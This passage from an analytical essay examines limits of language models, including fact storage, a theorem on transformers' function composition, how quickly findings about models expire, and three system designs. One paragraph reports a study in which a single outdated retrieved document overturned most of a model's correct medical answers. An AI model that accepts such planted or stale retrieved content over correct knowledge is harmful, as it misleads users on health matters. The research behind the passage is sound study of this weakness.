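The claim about scaffolding is harder to test, because no result could refute it if every improvement counts as scaffolding. But Ackermann and Emanuilov do make some specific predictions. They say that models often fail to explain why a television won't turn on after someone spills coffee on the remote control, and that models guess inconsistently about what "it" means in "The candle melted the plastic cup because it was too close". A fair test would give many new questions of these kinds to a transformer without search or other outside help. If the model did as well as people, the claim would be wrong, provided that its defenders had agreed beforehand not to count ordinary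 training as scaffolding.

The Licensing Oracle doesn't settle the matter either. Its results show that one external check worked on two narrow subjects, which is no evidence that every internal method must fail.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that rewards can't supply missing facts. But that problem affects any system that learns only from text, so replacing the transformer would not solve it.

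### Do models contain propositions?

In a 2025 conversation with Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker made a related argument about what neural networks store. He said "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", such as the statement that Paris is the capital of France. In his view, the networks blend things that tend to occur together, so their output is always plausible but not always factual.

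*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that representing truth internally is a necessary condition for a model to produce only true claims. On this account, only propositions can be true or false, and current models represent tokens instead, so they represent nothing that could be true or false. The paper adds that representing truth would not be enough, because the model would also need a reliable source of true propositions.

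The paper's main evidence comes from attempts to edit facts in trained models. In one experiment, a model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and researchers edited it to answer "Windhoek". The model then became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. According to the paper, a model has no separate place for each fact, so correcting one distorts others nearby.

The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic. He thinks a model's middle layers can combine concepts into propositions, and he cites evidence that they store factual associations. *Language Without Propositions* replies that editing these layers causes too many side effects, and proposes storing simple propositions directly as vectors in the model's first layer. It also wrongly says that post-training creates the middle layers' role. Pretraining shapes those layers before anyone edits a fact.

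The editing experiments show that facts share the same weights, but a model can still contain each of them. Similarly, a compressed photo album contains every picture, even though changing one byte can damage several.

To refute Pinker's claim, researchers would need to find an internal state that tracks whether a statement is true, and not just how familiar its words are. It would have to work on subjects they hadn't used to find it, and changing it would have to change the model's answers. The evidence so far only partly meets these conditions. The features that Lindsey and colleagues altered respond to familiarity, and Tan and colleagues' probes became much less accurate on consistent errors when tested on a new set of questions. Pinker's "nothing" is therefore too strong, but nobody has found a general marker of truth.

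Models seem to store more facts than they readily produce. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested. Recall was the main obstacle, and extra reasoning let models recover up to 65% of the facts they couldn't recall directly. This is hard to explain if models only blend words that occur together. However, testing what a model can answer doesn't show how it stores a fact.

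A simpler problem with the claim of necessity is that a system with a reliable procedure can produce nothing but truths without representing truth at all. A pocket calculator, for example, gives correct sums without storing propositions or marking any of them as true.

### A proved limit on combining facts

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves mathematically that part of a transformer can't do function composition, which means using the result of one lookup in another. For example, given a prompt that lists everyone's mother and every mother's profession, the model must find the profession of John's mother. Because the prompt contains all the facts, a wrong answer comes from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

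The proof involves three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows every mother's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question concerns Helen, so she must send her entire list. If there are n mothers and n possible professions, this takes n log₂ n bits.

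A single attention layer works under the same restriction. It has H heads, each of which adds up contributions from every part of the prompt. For each head, the list of professions contributes only d + 1 numbers of p bits each, where d is the length of the head's output. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, the layer can't always be right. Averaged over all possible lists and questions,

error rate ≥ (n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

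Suppose a layer has 32 heads, each with an output of 128 numbers stored in 16 bits. The list of professions can then contribute 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. With 10,000 mothers and 10,000 professions, Faye's list takes about 132,900 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time. This formula never guarantees an error rate above one-third, however long the lists become.

Chatbots have many layers, so a later layer can look up Helen's profession after an earlier one has found her name. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper networks have the same weakness. This theorem doesn't prove that, but they give examples of chatbots failing on much smaller lists.

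Written reasoning can have the same effect as an extra layer. A model that first writes "John's mother is Helen" splits one hard question into two easy ones. Peng and colleagues accept that a short written step can plausibly overcome the limit for a single composition. They also prove that one layer needs far more written text when the question chains many lookups.

Tools can remove the limit. Peng and colleagues call a knowledge graph "precisely the right tool" for the job. A program can follow the link from John to Helen and then to her profession, although the model still has to send the program the right query.

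A further theorem shows that transformers of any depth can't perform several elementary computations needed for multi-step problems, if a widely accepted conjecture about computer memory is true. The theorem about a single layer doesn't need any unproved assumption. Neither theorem relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned the time needed to solve certain logic problems and which AI systems refuted in October 2026.

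*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for one-layer state-space models, an alternative to transformers that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. Whatever its design, a system that must summarize the list of professions before identifying whose profession matters needs a summary of at least n log₂ n bits to answer every question correctly. Stated this way, the condition also suggests a remedy: letting the system go back to the list once it has identified Helen.

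### How long findings about models last

Tests of particular models become outdated much faster than proofs. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited claims about language models and repeated the experiments behind them on 20 newer models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026, and they called the claim expired if a fifth or less remained.

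| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Most of the expired claims were about failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text, or fabricating citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other models still did.

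Fake references have declined, although other models gave many wrong or nonexistent citations on HalluHard. The tasks also differ. A model writing a literature review can choose which works to cite, so it can stick to famous ones, whereas HalluHard requires a citation for every claim. The decline therefore doesn't show that models can now supply a reference for any claim.

The weakened claims included those about questions that combine two facts (like the one about John's mother), invented software packages, and hallucinations about niche subjects. But the same group includes social biases and judges' preference for long answers, which none of these theorems predicts, so we can't conclude that limits with a theoretical basis last longer. Queen and Zou didn't set out to compare claims that have a theory behind them with claims that don't.

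Slow publication makes the problem worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined more than 1,800 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. Queen and Zou found that most of their 50 claims had failed or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. A typical comparison may therefore describe a weakness that newer models no longer have.

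Lists of what current models get wrong go out of date as models change, which is a reason to prefer conditions. For the same reason, the failure of particular models is weak evidence that their architecture must fail. A theorem doesn't go out of date in this way, but it can stop mattering. The limit on one attention layer is as true as it was in 2024, but it has little bearing on a model that writes out its reasoning and can query a database.

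### Three designs

The table applies the conditions from earlier sections to three designs. The first is a model that searches for documents but has no special training to abstain. The second is specially trained to abstain but does not search. The third proposes formal proofs, and a checker such as Lean's kernel accepts or rejects them.

| Condition | Model with search | Model trained to abstain | Generator with proof checker |
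|---|---|---|---|
| Gets facts that its training text lacks | Yes, if the search finds them | No | Only what follows from its axioms |
| Can decline to answer | Only if developers add this | Yes | Yes, by returning no proof |
| Separates right answers from wrong ones | Partly, by whether the passages settle the question | Only as well as its confidence does | Yes, for formal proofs |
| Prevents guessing from paying off | Not through search alone | Yes, if errors cost enough in training | Yes, because wrong proofs fail |
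| Relies on something else being correct | The documents | The answers used in training | The formal statement and the checker |

The table alone rules out some plans. If 5% of users' questions have no answer in its documents, a model that searches but always answers can't keep its error rate below 1% unless it can answer most of those questions from memory. Training a model to abstain or adding a proof checker doesn't give it facts it lacks, such as a stranger's birthday. Combining search with abstention would fill most of the gaps in the first two columns, but the system would still repeat errors in its documents.

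The table doesn't include success rates, which determine whether a product is worth using. Developers have to build a system to find out how often its search succeeds, or whether training it to abstain makes it refuse nearly everything.

Parts can also interact in ways that the table doesn't predict. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested what happens when a model that can already give the current answer receives a document with an outdated one. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of the questions correctly. A single outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. According to the last row of the table, the documents must be correct, but only an experiment could show that an outdated one would overturn so many right answers, or that questions about software would be much less affected across the models tested.

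With a proof checker, the open question is whether the generator can find a proof. The checker's standard for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clear long before Alpöge and Claude produced one, but nobody could have predicted their success from that standard.
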